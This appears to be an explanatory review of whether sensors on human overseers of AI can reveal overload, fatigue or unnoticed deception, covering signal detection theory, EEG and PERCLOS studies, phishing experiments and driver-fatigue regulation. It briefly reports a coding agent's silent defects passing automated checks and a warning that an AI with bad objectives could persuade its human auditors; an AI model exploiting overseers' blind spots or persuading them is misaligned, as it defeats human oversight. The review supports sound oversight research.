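# Can physiological and expressive signals from overseers reveal when they are being deceived or overloaded?

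## What is an overseer asked to do, and what can sensors measure?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning people to watch an automated system, judge its output and step in when something is wrong. Radiologists do this when they check a program's reading of a brain scan, as do programmers when they review code written by an AI agent. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. Overseers get tired, distracted and overloaded, and they sometimes accept a wrong answer without suspecting an error. Researchers in aviation, driving and control rooms have long used sensors on the eyes, skin, heart and brain to estimate the mental states of people who supervise machines. Whether the same sensors would help an overseer of AI depends on which of these states cause measurable changes in the body, and on whether a bodily signal could ever show that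 the AI's output is false.

### The overseer's task

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop in which the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides what to do, intervenes, and monitors the result. In one example, a program analyses head scans for bleeding, marks suspect regions and gives a probability. A radiologist who sees that the program has missed a bleed weighs the danger to the patient, overrides the program and changes the report. Other staff may also oversee the program, such as a safety officer who looks for drift in its errors over weeks. Physiological sensors are mainly relevant to the person who judges single outputs as they arrive.

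On this account, monitoring is a signal-detection task, an idea Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) had already developed in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. The overseer looks for cues that something is wrong and acts once the evidence seems strong enough. This can fail because the cue is not on the screen, because the overseer does not notice it, or because the overseer misreads it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed the last two failures in 36 people who worked with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that it passed the automated checks but broke a requirement. In one task, the code had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a balance other than zero. Participants' targeted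 checks produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35 of 71 tasks with a silent defect, and in five of those 35 they did not recognize what the evidence meant.

Signal detection theory describes an overseer's performance with two numbers, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) explains in terms of accepting and rejecting AI recommendations. A hit is the rejection of a flawed output and a false alarm is the rejection of a sound one. Discrimination, written d′, measures how far apart flawed and sound work look to the overseer. The criterion, c, is where the overseer draws the line between them. With H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate, and z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve:

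d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

An overseer who rejects 80% of flawed outputs and 20% of sound ones has a d′ of about 1.7 and a criterion of 0. A colleague who rejects 95% of flawed outputs and 50% of sound ones has almost the same d′, about 1.6, but a criterion of −0.8. The colleague catches more errors by rejecting more outputs of both kinds, and is no better at telling good work from bad. Calculating d′ or the criterion requires knowing which outputs were flawed, for instance because a tester planted the errors.

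The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that adding a human to a decision process does not inherently improve outcomes. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) proposed four conditions for an effective overseer, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) put them in plain terms. The overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, the motivation to do the job properly, and self-control, which a fatigued or drunk person lacks. Physiological sensors are most directly relevant to self-control. A convincing falsehood undermines the overseer's knowledge, and it can do so even when the overseer is rested, willing and fully authorised to act.

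The knowledge condition becomes harder to meet as AI systems improve. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI reliably even when its work is too long or too hard for them to check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues, which concerns systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". In debate, one method reviewed in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments. Process supervision scores the intermediate steps of reasoning. Other methods split a large task into pieces small enough to check, or give the reviewer an AI assistant. In an early experiment described in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), such an assistant helped people find more flaws in text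 summaries. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight protocols in production.

Most of these methods still rely on a person's judgement, and that person can be persuaded. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems shifted people's views on policy issues 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did. They warn that a system with bad objectives could use persuasion on its human auditors.

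### Six states that an overseer may be in

*Overload* is the state that researchers have studied longest. *Human Mental Workload*, a survey of the field, treats workload as how much of a person's finite mental resources a task uses. Overload begins when the task demands more than the person has available, so the same queue of outputs may overload a novice but not an expert. *Examining the Mental Workload Associated With Digital Health Technologies in Health Care* also describes underload, in which the task demands too little and performance also suffers.

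*Tiredness* can follow from either. *Multimodal Physiological and Behavioral Measures to Estimate Human States and Decisions* (Neubauer, Schaefer and colleagues, 2020), a review from the US Army Research Laboratory, distinguishes active fatigue, caused by sustained hard work, from passive fatigue, caused by long monotonous stretches such as watching automation run. Passive fatigue is probably the greater hazard for someone who mostly watches.

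A *complacent* overseer may be wide awake but checks a system less often than its reliability and the consequences of failure warrant. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reports that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention. In automation bias, a closely related problem, people follow a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence themselves.

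*Confusion* and *suspicion* both involve a sense that something does not fit. A confused overseer cannot make sense of the output, while a suspicious one also wonders whether somebody, or the system, is being misleading. *The construct of suspicion* (Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield, 2014) defines suspicion as the simultaneous presence of uncertainty, extra mental work and a perception of possible ill intent. According to the literature reviewed in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, suspicion weakens the usual tendency to believe others, but its effect on accuracy is mixed. In some experiments, suspicious people caught more lies but also disbelieved more truths, which looks more like a lower threshold for disbelief than a better ability to tell lies from truths.

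*Unnoticed deception*, the acceptance of a false or faked item as true or real, differs from overload, tiredness, complacency, confusion and suspicion because it depends on whether the person's belief matches the world, not just on the person's state. That state may be ordinary, since a false belief can feel exactly like a true one. In the coding study, Dissanayake and colleagues had 43 confidence ratings for silent defects that participants missed, and 34 of them were 4 or 5 out of 5. Heart and breathing measures from a smartwatch did not reliably differ between the defects that people fixed and those they left in place, although averages over a whole task could hide a brief reaction.

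The claim that a signal shows an overseer is in no condition to judge therefore needs separate evidence from the claim that a signal shows an output is false. An overseer may be drowsy while approving good work, or alert while approving a fabrication.

### What the sensors record

Most of the figures below for the eyes, face, heart, skin and EEG come from Neubauer and colleagues. Speeds are approximate and refer to how soon a usable reading is available, which can take far longer than the time between the device's samples.

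| Sensor | What it records | How fast | How intrusive | What disturbs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye tracker | Direction of gaze | Milliseconds | Camera near the screen, or special glasses | Head movement, spectacles, poor calibration |
| Pupil measurement | Pupil diameter | About 0.5–3 seconds to peak | Usually the same camera | Room light, screen brightness |
| Eyelid measurement | Blinks and eye closure | A minute or so for a stable average | Camera | Glare, spectacles, looking down |
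| Facial movement | Contractions of facial muscles | Under a second | Camera, or electrodes on the face | Talking, eating, squinting, a covered face |
| Voice analysis | Pitch, loudness, tempo, pauses | Seconds of speech | Microphone | Noise, illness, silence |
| Heart rate | Beats per minute | Seconds | Watch or chest electrodes | Movement, posture, exercise |
| Heart-rate variability | Variation in time between beats | Usually minutes | Watch or chest electrodes | Breathing, posture, age, fitness |
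| Skin conductance | Sweat-related changes in conductivity | 1–4 seconds to begin | Electrodes, usually on the hand or wrist | Movement, deep breaths, heat |
| EEG | Electrical activity at the scalp | Milliseconds | Electrode cap or headband | Blinks, muscles, nearby electrical equipment |
| fNIRS | Blood oxygenation near the brain's surface | Several seconds | Headband or cap with lights | Hair, movement, blood flow in the scalp |

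An eye tracker separates gaze into fixations, when the eyes rest on something, and saccades, the quick jumps between fixations. Fixations of roughly 150 to 900 milliseconds tend to accompany mental processing, while longer ones may indicate staring. The tracker can show that a reader looked at a sentence, but not that they understood it. Its camera can usually measure the pupils and eyelids too. The standard eyelid measure is PERCLOS, the share of a time window in which the lids are at least 80% closed.

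Human coders or software break a facial expression into action units, each corresponding to a muscle or muscle group. Inferring an emotion from those units is a separate, contested step. For example, the muscle that draws the eyebrows together in a frown also does so when a person squints in bright sunlight. Voice analysis has a more basic limitation, since overseers do much of their work in silence.

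Heart-rate variability is calculated from the intervals between heartbeats. A common measure, RMSSD, is the square root of the average squared difference between successive intervals. For example, intervals of 900, 950 and 910 milliseconds have differences of 50 and −40, which give an RMSSD of about 45 milliseconds, close to the average of 42 in the data that Neubauer and colleagues cite. Real recordings need many more beats, and some variability measures need at least four minutes of data. Wearable optical sensors make recording easier but reduce its quality. Dissanayake and colleagues, for example, discarded the pulse signal from their smart glasses because it was too noisy.

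Skin conductance has a slowly changing level and short responses to events. Similar responses also occur one to three times a minute with no identifiable trigger, so an analyst who wants to link a response to a particular output must look in a narrow window just after the output appeared.

EEG (electroencephalography) records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Analysts either measure the strength of its rhythms, such as theta (4–8 cycles a second) and alpha (8–12), or average many recordings aligned to the same kind of event, such as the appearance of a word. This average is called an event-related potential. fNIRS (functional near-infrared spectroscopy) shines light through the scalp and estimates blood oxygenation from the light that returns. Blood flow lags brain activity by several seconds, so fNIRS is better for comparing whole tasks than for comparing words.

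### From a signal to a state

An overseer's pupils might widen while she reads an AI's summary of a contract because the passage is difficult, a clause alarms her, the subject interests her, or the screen has darkened. The pupil's resting diameter ranges from about 2 to 8 millimetres. Mental load typically adds only 0.1 to 1 millimetre, so a modest change in light can mask its effect. In 2020, Neubauer and colleagues reported that no widely accepted model could predict how light affects the pupil when a person views complex scenes.

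Other signals are also ambiguous. EEG theta activity rises with demands on working memory and also with drowsiness. More alpha activity may mean inattention, or the selective attention that expert performance requires. Neubauer and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to label a skin response as attention, anxiety or anger without knowing what provoked it.

Experimenters narrow down the possible causes of a reading by holding the light constant, comparing people with their own baseline and tying each reading to a known event. Neubauer and colleagues also argue for combining sensors, because a single state affects several signals at once. This probably helps, but less than one might expect from the number of sensors, because the pupil, heart and sweat glands all respond to the autonomic nervous system, which regulates involuntary bodily functions. When their signals agree, this is better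 evidence that a person is aroused than of what caused the arousal.

Studies that turn signals into a verdict usually report how well the verdict matches the truth. Suppose an overseer was overloaded in 20 of 100 review sessions. A detector flags 16 of those 20, which is a *sensitivity* of 80%. It does not flag 72 of the other 80, which is a *specificity* of 90%. Some researchers also use "sensitivity" for d′, a different quantity.

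Moving the detector's threshold improves one figure and worsens the other. The *AUC* (area under the curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Suppose three overloaded sessions score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two normal ones score 0.6 and 0.3. The overloaded session scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one overloaded and one normal session, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

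None of these figures gives the chance that a particular alarm is correct, because that depends on how common the state is. In the 100 sessions, 16 of the detector's 24 alarms were correct. If only 10 of 1,000 sessions involved overload, the same detector would catch 8 of them and raise 99 false alarms. About 7% of its alarms would be correct, although its sensitivity, specificity and AUC would be unchanged.

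## Can sensors tell when an overseer is overloaded?

Experimenters can produce overload by giving a person more to remember or more instruments to watch, then look for changes in the sensor recordings. Many use the n-back task, in which numbers or letters appear one at a time and the participant decides whether the current one matches the one shown *n* steps earlier. A participant doing a 1-back needs to remember only the previous item, while one doing a 3-back has to remember the last three and update them about every two seconds.

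### How the body responds to a harder task

As the task gets harder, the pupils widen slightly. EEG theta activity strengthens over the front of the head, and alpha activity usually weakens over the parietal area, towards the back. The heart tends to beat a little faster and with less variability, because the vagus nerve, which slows the heart and varies its rhythm with the breath, loses some of its influence. Blood flow in the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, increases by more than the working tissue needs, so fNIRS shows a rise in oxygenated haemoglobin and a smaller fall in deoxygenated haemoglobin.

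These signals track a person's effort, which rises with demand only while the person keeps trying. The signals level off when someone reaches the limit of their capacity. If the person then gives up, the signals drift back towards their values in an easy task. *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics* (Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 19 people who had attempted a 6-back memory task, which it calls impossible. It suggests that participants may have withdrawn effort, leaving the 6-back less taxing than the 3-back. An overwhelmed overseer who starts approving everything unread could likewise produce much the same sensor readings as a colleague with an easy queue, although their error rates would differ.

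Researchers have not agreed on which signal to use. *Capturing Mental Workload Through Physiological Sensors in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Pereira, Sigcha and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies of people working alongside industrial robots. Thirteen of the studies measured brain activity, ten measured heart activity, seven measured skin conductance and four measured eye activity. The median study had 13 participants, and one had two. In 19 studies, researchers also asked participants about their experience, usually with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on factors such as mental demand, time pressure and effort.

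Nobody can measure workload directly and check the sensors against it, so these experiments treat either the difficulty the experimenter assigned or the participant's own rating as the "true" state. Neither is exact; for example, a practised operator may find the hard condition comfortable.

### Alarms that pilots do not hear

A missed alarm is a more definite outcome for researchers to predict than a level of workload. Giraudet, St-Louis and colleagues (2015), in *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?*, cite aircraft accidents in which pilots failed to react to critical warning sounds. Psychologists call the failure to notice a clearly audible sound *inattentional deafness*. Laboratory evidence that demanding tasks cause it is mixed. *The unnoticed zoo* describes an early experiment in which 21 of 28 people noticed an unexpected tone when there was little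 else to perceive, but only seven did when there was a lot. Other researchers later failed to find the effect in four experiments with sounds.

Flight simulators produce misses much more reliably. In *Benchmarking cEEGrid and Solid Gel-Based Electrodes to Classify Inattentional Deafness*, Somon, Giebeler and colleagues (2022) put 11 trainee or licensed private pilots in a motion simulator and analysed data from ten. Each pilot flew two approaches and landings at Toulouse in a crosswind, using an unfamiliar procedure, while a sound played every 1.5 to 3.5 seconds. A quarter of the sounds were targets, and the pilot had to respond to each target by pressing a trigger on the control stick. The pilots missed 34.7% of the targets, compared with about 5% in the usual laboratory versions of the task.

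The researchers recorded EEG with two light systems, an eight-electrode cap and a strip of electrodes around each ear. A classifier used the EEG that followed a single target to predict whether the pilot had heard it, and the researchers checked the prediction against whether the pilot had pressed the trigger. Accuracy was modest, at just over 70% with the cap and up to 71.5% with the strips. Always answering "heard" would have been right for 65.3% of the targets, so the gain over a fixed answer may be small, depending on the mix of trials in the test data.

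The EEG also hints at why overloaded pilots miss sounds. About 100 milliseconds after a sound, the averaged recording normally shows a negative wave, the N1, which reflects the sound's physical features. About 350 milliseconds after a target sound, it shows a positive wave, the P3 or P300, which is associated with recognising that the sound matters. In an earlier simulator experiment by Dehais and colleagues, summarised by Somon and colleagues, pilots missed 58% of the targets, and both waves were smaller for the missed ones. The smaller N1 suggests that load had already weakened the brain's response to the sound at an early stage of hearing, before the pilot could have judged its importance. A brain-imaging experiment with a simulated aerobatic flight also found signs that an overloaded attention system inhibits the auditory cortex.

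Massé, Bartheye and Fabre (2022), in *Classification of Electrophysiological Signatures With Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, varied the load within each flight. Twenty-four male students at the French air force academy each made six landings in a glider simulator while listening for an alarm tone. In the first part of the approach, they had no other task. Once they began the turn towards the runway, they also had to count backwards from 100 in threes. The students detected 83.8% of the alarms in the first part and 61.2% in the second.

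For each student, the researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the trials and tested it on the remaining 20%. The best version used the strength of two EEG rhythms, alpha and the slower delta, and averaged 76.4% accuracy. With so few trials per student, a classifier could plausibly have reached 61% by chance. Individual results ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, so the method worked very well for some students and failed for at least one. A classifier trained on all the students' pooled data reached 72.3%. The P300 was slightly smaller for missed alarms here too, but the difference was not statistically significant.

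The classifier may also have partly picked up movement, because pilots pressed a button only when they heard the alarm. Under heavy load, the press came 609 milliseconds after the tone on average, well inside the one second of EEG that the researchers analysed. Massé and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that movement-related activity could still serve as a marker. But the aircraft can register a button press without EEG. A brain-based detector would be most useful for alarms that call for no immediate action, where there would be no press to detect.

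*The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness*, a paper on air traffic control, presents analysis after the event as more promising than live detection. Such analysis could show, for instance, which alarm designs people tend to miss. Live detection is harder because the brain's response to a single sound is small compared with the noise in the recording.

To find the response to an alarm, the analyst must know to within a fraction of a second when the alarm sounded. The same method could show whether an overseer of AI noticed a warning message on the screen. It is less suited to showing whether they noticed an error in an AI's summary of a contract, because nobody knows beforehand which word is wrong.

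### New people, new days and new tasks

An accuracy figure means little unless we know how the researchers separated the training data from the test data. Suppose an overseer does a minute of hard work and then a minute of easy work. The researchers cut each minute into 60 one-second pieces, shuffle them all, train the classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. Nearly every test piece was then recorded a second before or after a training piece. If an electrode slipped during the hard minute, or the overseer happened to be squinting, the classifier can learn to recognise that minute and label its test pieces correctly without having learned anything about workload.

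White and Power (2023), in *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy*, used EEG recordings of 15 people watching film clips with positive, neutral or negative content. They randomly swapped the labels of half the clips, so the labels no longer had anything to do with emotion. When data from the same clip could appear in both the training and test sets, a classifier still assigned the meaningless "negative" and "neutral" labels with 92.1% accuracy, compared with 90.9% for the real labels. When they kept each clip entirely in one set, accuracy on the meaningless labels was no better than chance.

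The stricter method is also biased. In a second experiment, White and Power compared both methods with a better estimate of the true accuracy. Shuffling overstated accuracy by up to 25%, while keeping blocks whole understated it by up to 11%.

Schroeder and colleagues made a similar comparison for workload, using n-back recordings from 74 people in three experiments. The table below shows how accurately two of their classifiers told an easier n-back from a harder one, where guessing would give 50%. The data and classifiers are the same in every row.

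| Method of dividing the data | Simple classifier | More flexible classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the first block, test on later blocks | 59.4% | 65.9% |
| Leave out one block at a time | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| Cut into ten segments, regardless of blocks | 65.0% | 81.8% |
| Shuffle all the two-second pieces | 66.0% | 85.2% |

The top row comes closest to what a workplace could expect after calibrating the sensor once for a new overseer. The flexible classifier gains most from shuffling because it has more freedom to fit accidental features of a block, so a researcher who relied on the bottom row would overrate it. Readers often cannot tell which row a published result corresponds to. In a review that Schroeder and colleagues cite, 93% of studies named their general testing method, but only 25% gave details of how they had split the data. The missed-alarm experiments are probably less exposed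 to this bias, since heard and missed alarms are mixed within the same landing.

All of these tests use the same people and the same task for training and testing. Even a change of day makes workload much harder to estimate. Roy, Hinss and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the First Passive Brain-Computer Interface Competition on Cross-Session Workload Estimation*, describe a contest they organised in 2021. Fifteen volunteers came to the laboratory three times, exactly a week apart, and worked on a NASA test that simulates a flight crew's tasks. At the easiest of three levels, they kept a moving target centred and watched some gauges. At the hardest, they also managed fuel and answered radio messages. Questionnaires, performance and heart data confirmed that the levels differed in workload.

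The contestants received labelled EEG from the first two sessions and had to identify the workload level in two-second pieces of the third. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, and luck could plausibly raise that to 38%. The best of the ten valid entries reached 54.26%, and three did no better than chance. Those three used large neural networks that had performed very well when their teams tested them across the first two sessions.

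How well a classifier works on a new person depends heavily on calibration. *Simultaneous Classification of Both Mental Workload and Stress Level* (2022) reports 72.2% accuracy at telling easy from difficult work using transfer learning, in which the researchers trained a classifier on other people's EEG and then adapted it to the new person. Without the adaptation, accuracy was about 57%, not far above guessing. Classifiers trained only on the person's own data reached about 60%, perhaps because one person provides too little data. On this evidence, a headset would not work well for a new overseer without calibration.

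A classifier trained to detect mental workload from brain activity on one task does not generalise well to others. In *Assessment of mental workload across cognitive tasks using a passive brain-computer interface*, Gallegos Ayala, Haslacher and colleagues (2023) explain that the brain activity that accompanies hard work depends on the kind of work. They developed an algorithm that isolates the frontal theta rhythm, hoping to find a more general signal of workload.

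*Evaluation of a New Lightweight EEG Technology for Translational Applications* (2022) reports better results. An EEG system calibrated on simple laboratory tasks distinguished two levels of workload in a different task with an AUC above 0.8, as good as when it was calibrated on that task itself. However, it had 40 seconds of data for each decision, whereas the contestants in 2021 had two seconds and had to distinguish three levels. Slow, coarse readings may therefore carry over to new work better than fast, detailed ones. Such a reading could show that the last few minutes of reviewing were difficult, but probably not which output made them difficult.

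Workload sensors are becoming easier to wear faster than they are becoming reliable across different tasks. *A Feasibility Study of Using an In-Ear EEG System* (2026) reports just over 70% accuracy at separating low from high workload with electrodes worn in the ear. The tasks were mental arithmetic and finger tapping, and the accuracy held up when the researchers combined the two. But this doesn't show that the classifier would work on a third task. An overseer might review a contract, some code and a medical summary in one day, and I know of no reason to expect the same calibration to work for all three.

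### Overload and deceptive messages

Studies of phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or money, offer some of the most direct evidence on whether overload makes people easier to deceive. In *Phishing detection in multitasking contexts*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran two online experiments in which people judged emails while keeping other information in memory. Binghamton University's *Phishing emails and multitasking don’t mix, new study shows* gives the number of participants as 977. Some had to remember eight digits and others two, according to Y94's short news item *Multitasking Makes Workers More Vulnerable To Phishing Scams* (2025). Those with more to remember judged the emails less accurately.

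The statistics for this drop in accuracy look less dramatic than the word "plummeted", which Parker (2025) uses in the press release *Multitasking Raises Risk of Phishing, UAlbany Study Finds*. mr-branding's *Under Pressure, Even Trained Users Miss the Signs of Phishing* (2025), a blog post made with the help of AI tools, gives a regression coefficient of −0.124 for the effect of high load on accuracy in the first experiment, with a p-value of .049, just below the conventional limit of .05.

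The second experiment tested a remedy and produced stronger evidence. Before checking the inbox, half the participants saw a brief reminder to watch for phishing, and they judged the emails better than the rest (a coefficient of 0.230, p < .001). The reminder also reduced the harm from memory load. It helped most with emails that promised a reward, since threats tend to put people on their guard anyway. Lu and colleagues explain this with a theory that goals compete for a place in memory, so a busy person loses track of the goal of checking. If they are right, overload makes people forget to look for deception more than it makes them unable to recognise it.

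These experiments didn't include physiological measurements, but *The Impact of Workload on Phishing Susceptibility* (Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues, 2024) did. The researchers asked 26 people to stand in for a sick colleague who was organising an event, and to fill in a planning spreadsheet using the colleague's emails. Participants received 15 emails in one 15-minute session and 30 in the other. Each session included two phishing emails, one of which looked relevant to the job.

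The sensors registered the difference between the quiet and busy sessions. Skin conductance peaks rose from 3.63 to 5.26 a minute in the busy session, although the wristbands gave usable data for only 14 people. The typical fixation lengthened from 166 to 191 milliseconds. Participants also rated the busy session as more demanding and spent about 11 seconds on each email, down from 21. Yet only eight people clicked on a phishing link or attachment in the busy session, compared with twelve in the quiet one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

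One likely explanation is that busy people ignored whatever seemed unrelated to their job. Nobody clicked on the less relevant phishing email in the busy session, while five people did in the quiet one. An overseer whose job is to judge outputs that may be false would not be protected in this way. But clicks on the relevant phishing email did not rise under load either, with 11 in the quiet session and eight in the busy one. The experiment used only two phishing emails per session, so it could have missed a real effect, and people who left an email unread had not necessarily recognised it as a fraud.

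Zhuo and colleagues also mention an earlier phishing study in which people with a higher mental load were harder to deceive, because the load came from examining whether the messages were legitimate. An overseer's pupils and heart may respond to the effort of careful checking much as they do to an unrelated phone call. A high reading is therefore a reason to doubt the overseer's judgement only if separate evidence shows that the demands exceed what the person can manage, or that the effort is going into something other than checking.

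Even a perfect overload detector would give information about the overseer's judgement, not about the output being judged. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 outputs from an AI are flawed. An overseer with a manageable workload wrongly approves 20% of the flawed outputs, an overloaded one approves 40%, and both approve 90% of the sound ones. The first overseer then approves 810 sound outputs and 20 flawed ones, so 2.4% of the approvals are mistakes. The overloaded overseer approves 810 sound outputs and 40 flawed ones, so 4.7% are mistakes. An approval from the overloaded overseer is nearly twice as likely to be a mistake, which could justify a second look, but the overload doesn't affect how many outputs are flawed or which ones.

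An overseer's strain could correlate with errors in the output if long, tangled outputs both strain the reader and contain more errors. Sensor readings would then be higher on average for flawed outputs, but they would be just as high for a long, tangled output that was correct.

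## Can they tell when an overseer is too tired?

An overseer with a manageable queue may still be too tired to review it well. Someone who has been awake for 20 hours is *sleepy*, especially at night, while someone who has reviewed contracts for hours may be *fatigued* by the effort without being ready to fall asleep. Even a well-rested person watching a reliable system for rare faults tends to miss more of them over time, which psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*.

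An overseer's sensitivity (d′ in signal detection theory) may fall, so that flawed and sound outputs look more alike. Their criterion, the strength of evidence they need before rejecting an output, may also rise, because after an hour without a fault they expect none. Sensors are best at detecting sleepiness, largely because sleepy people's eyelids droop, but both of these changes can happen while the eyes stay open.

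### Measuring closed eyelids

If an overseer's eyelids are at least 80% closed for a total of 9 seconds in a minute, PERCLOS is 9/60, or 15%.

Not all devices calculate PERCLOS the same way, as Abe (2023) explains in *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness*. Some leave out quick blinks and others count them. If quick blinks made up 3 of the 9 seconds of eye closure, a device that left them out would report 10% for the same minute. Some researchers treat an eye as closed at 70% or 75%, and cameras sample the eyelids anywhere from 2 to 120 times a second. An alarm threshold that works on one device may therefore be wrong for another.

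Researchers devised PERCLOS for drivers in 1994. In 1998, Dinges and colleagues compared it with the psychomotor vigilance test, in which a person presses a button as soon as a signal appears, and a very late or missing response counts as a lapse. They kept ten healthy adults awake for 42 hours and scored their eyelids from video. PERCLOS rose as lapses became more frequent, and it tracked them better than the EEG and blink measures did. NHTSA's *Evaluation of Techniques for Ocular Measurement as an Index of Fatigue*, the US road-safety agency's report on the study, called PERCLOS a generally useful and reliable index of lapses in visual attention.

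PERCLOS also rises when sleepy people miss sounds. Closed eyelids don't block sound, so the measure must reflect reduced alertness and not just a blocked view.

### Tired people with open eyes

Later results were more mixed. The table shows some of the studies that Abe reviewed.

| Participants | Comparison | Task | PERCLOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 drivers aged 21–33 | 29 hours awake or a night's sleep | Driving on a closed track | Rose |
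| 17 drivers aged 50–65 | 29 hours awake or a night's sleep | Driving on a closed track | No change |
| 41 adults | No sleep loss, or 2 or 4 hours' loss | Simulated driving | No change |
| 89 drivers | Night or afternoon | Automated driving on a motorway | Rose at night |
| 32 controllers at a terminal control unit | Evening and night or daytime shifts | Reaction-time test | Rose in the evening and at night |
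| 35 controllers at another type of unit | Evening and night or daytime shifts | Reaction-time test | No difference |
| 10 adults | 14 to 28 hours awake | Simulated drone control | No change |

The older drivers are the most worrying case. After a night without sleep they drifted more within their lanes, so they were impaired, but their eyelid measurements did not show it. Abe suggests that they may have been inattentive without falling asleep. The drone control result is weaker evidence against PERCLOS. In that experiment, PERCLOS also did not rise during the reaction-time test, where other researchers have repeatedly seen an increase, so the equipment may have been at fault.

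Office workers probably lose two to four hours of sleep much more often than they miss a whole night. If the simulated driving result holds for desk work, PERCLOS would miss many tired overseers.

Working for a long time affects the eyelids mainly in people who are already sleepy. PERCLOS rises with time spent on the reaction-time test, but the rise is larger in people who have been awake for 20 to 34 hours. On real roads, the rise is especially large at night. A rested reviewer might therefore show little change at the end of a long afternoon.

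Watching a machine do the work can make people drowsier. In a driving simulator, people's eyes were closed more of the time when the car drove itself than when they drove, particularly if they were short of sleep. On a real motorway in daytime, automation made no such difference. Abe suggests that real danger may keep people awake. Reviewing text at a desk involves no physical danger, so it is probably closer to the simulator in this respect.

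PERCLOS is also no longer clearly the best measure in driving studies. Blink duration, steering patterns, and EEG combined with eye movements have each outperformed it in at least one comparison, though none has done so consistently.

### Cameras in trucks and warnings in cars

The company Seeing Machines sells a camera system called Guardian that monitors drivers of commercial vehicles. When it detects fatigue or distraction, it warns the driver with sound and vibration, and staff at a monitoring centre can alert the driver's manager. Mining companies use similar cameras in their haul trucks.

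Seeing Machines' *Importance of real time in cab and external feedback in managing fatigue* (2025) summarises a 2017 study of an Australian truck fleet by Fitzharris and colleagues. The researchers first recorded fatigue events without telling anyone, then turned on warnings in the cab, and then added feedback to managers. According to the company, feedback to managers significantly reduced fatigue events. But the periods followed one another, so other changes in the fleet could have contributed. The study also counted events that the camera detected, which could fall without a matching fall in crashes.

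Dinges and colleagues tested a broader package of feedback, including PERCLOS and lane-keeping, with 38 truck drivers. Each driver spent two weeks without feedback and then two weeks with it. With feedback, the drivers were less drowsy at night, kept a steadier position in their lanes, and slept longer on their days off. However, extra reaction-time tests suggested that attending to the devices took effort. Since the drivers received several kinds of feedback together, the study cannot show how much PERCLOS contributed.

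The National Transport Commission's *Heavy Vehicle Driver Fatigue Project*, an Australian government study, used a threshold set to give few false alarms, even though it would miss some drowsy episodes. The NRMA, an Australian motoring organisation, describes a test of another sensor, a steering wheel that measured the driver's heartbeat. The wheel lost much of its data because drivers moved their hands so often, and it raised no fatigue alarms during the study, although some drivers were clearly impaired.

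The European Union requires a drowsiness warning in new cars, vans, trucks and buses that can exceed 70 km/h, but the standard is low. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) requires the system to work without biometric information such as facial recognition. The system relies mainly on steering and lane position. It must warn the driver by level 8 on a nine-point scale, defined as "sleepy, some effort to keep awake".

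To get approval, a manufacturer must test the system on at least ten people, who usually rate their own sleepiness about every five minutes. The system can pass by catching more than 40% of drowsy episodes on average, or 35% in tests on an open road. The Commission defended the low target by citing the "relative immaturity of existing technologies".

The regulation requires manufacturers to minimise errors, but it sets no numerical limit on false alarms. The pass mark depends only on sensitivity, so a system that warned every driver continuously would score 100%.

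Distraction warnings are a more recent requirement, compulsory in all new cars and vans since 7 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). Service Public, the French government's information site, describes a camera behind the steering wheel that monitors the driver's attention. A proposed United Nations regulation based on the EU rule, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026), defines the target as prolonged visual distraction from driving.

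### One pilot awake in the cockpit

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during the cruise on long flights while the other flies alone, for up to two and a half hours at a time. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The EU paid for it, and the Dutch and German aerospace centres did most of the research.

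EASA concluded on its project page that, with current cockpit designs, an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" when one pilot flies alone during the cruise. Its main concerns included monitoring for incapacitated pilots, fatigue and drowsiness, grogginess after waking, and the loss of cross-checks between pilots. The page is undated, but a trade news report, AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025), covered the conclusion on 20 June 2025. Despite the report's headline, the conclusion is not about flying a whole trip with a single pilot.

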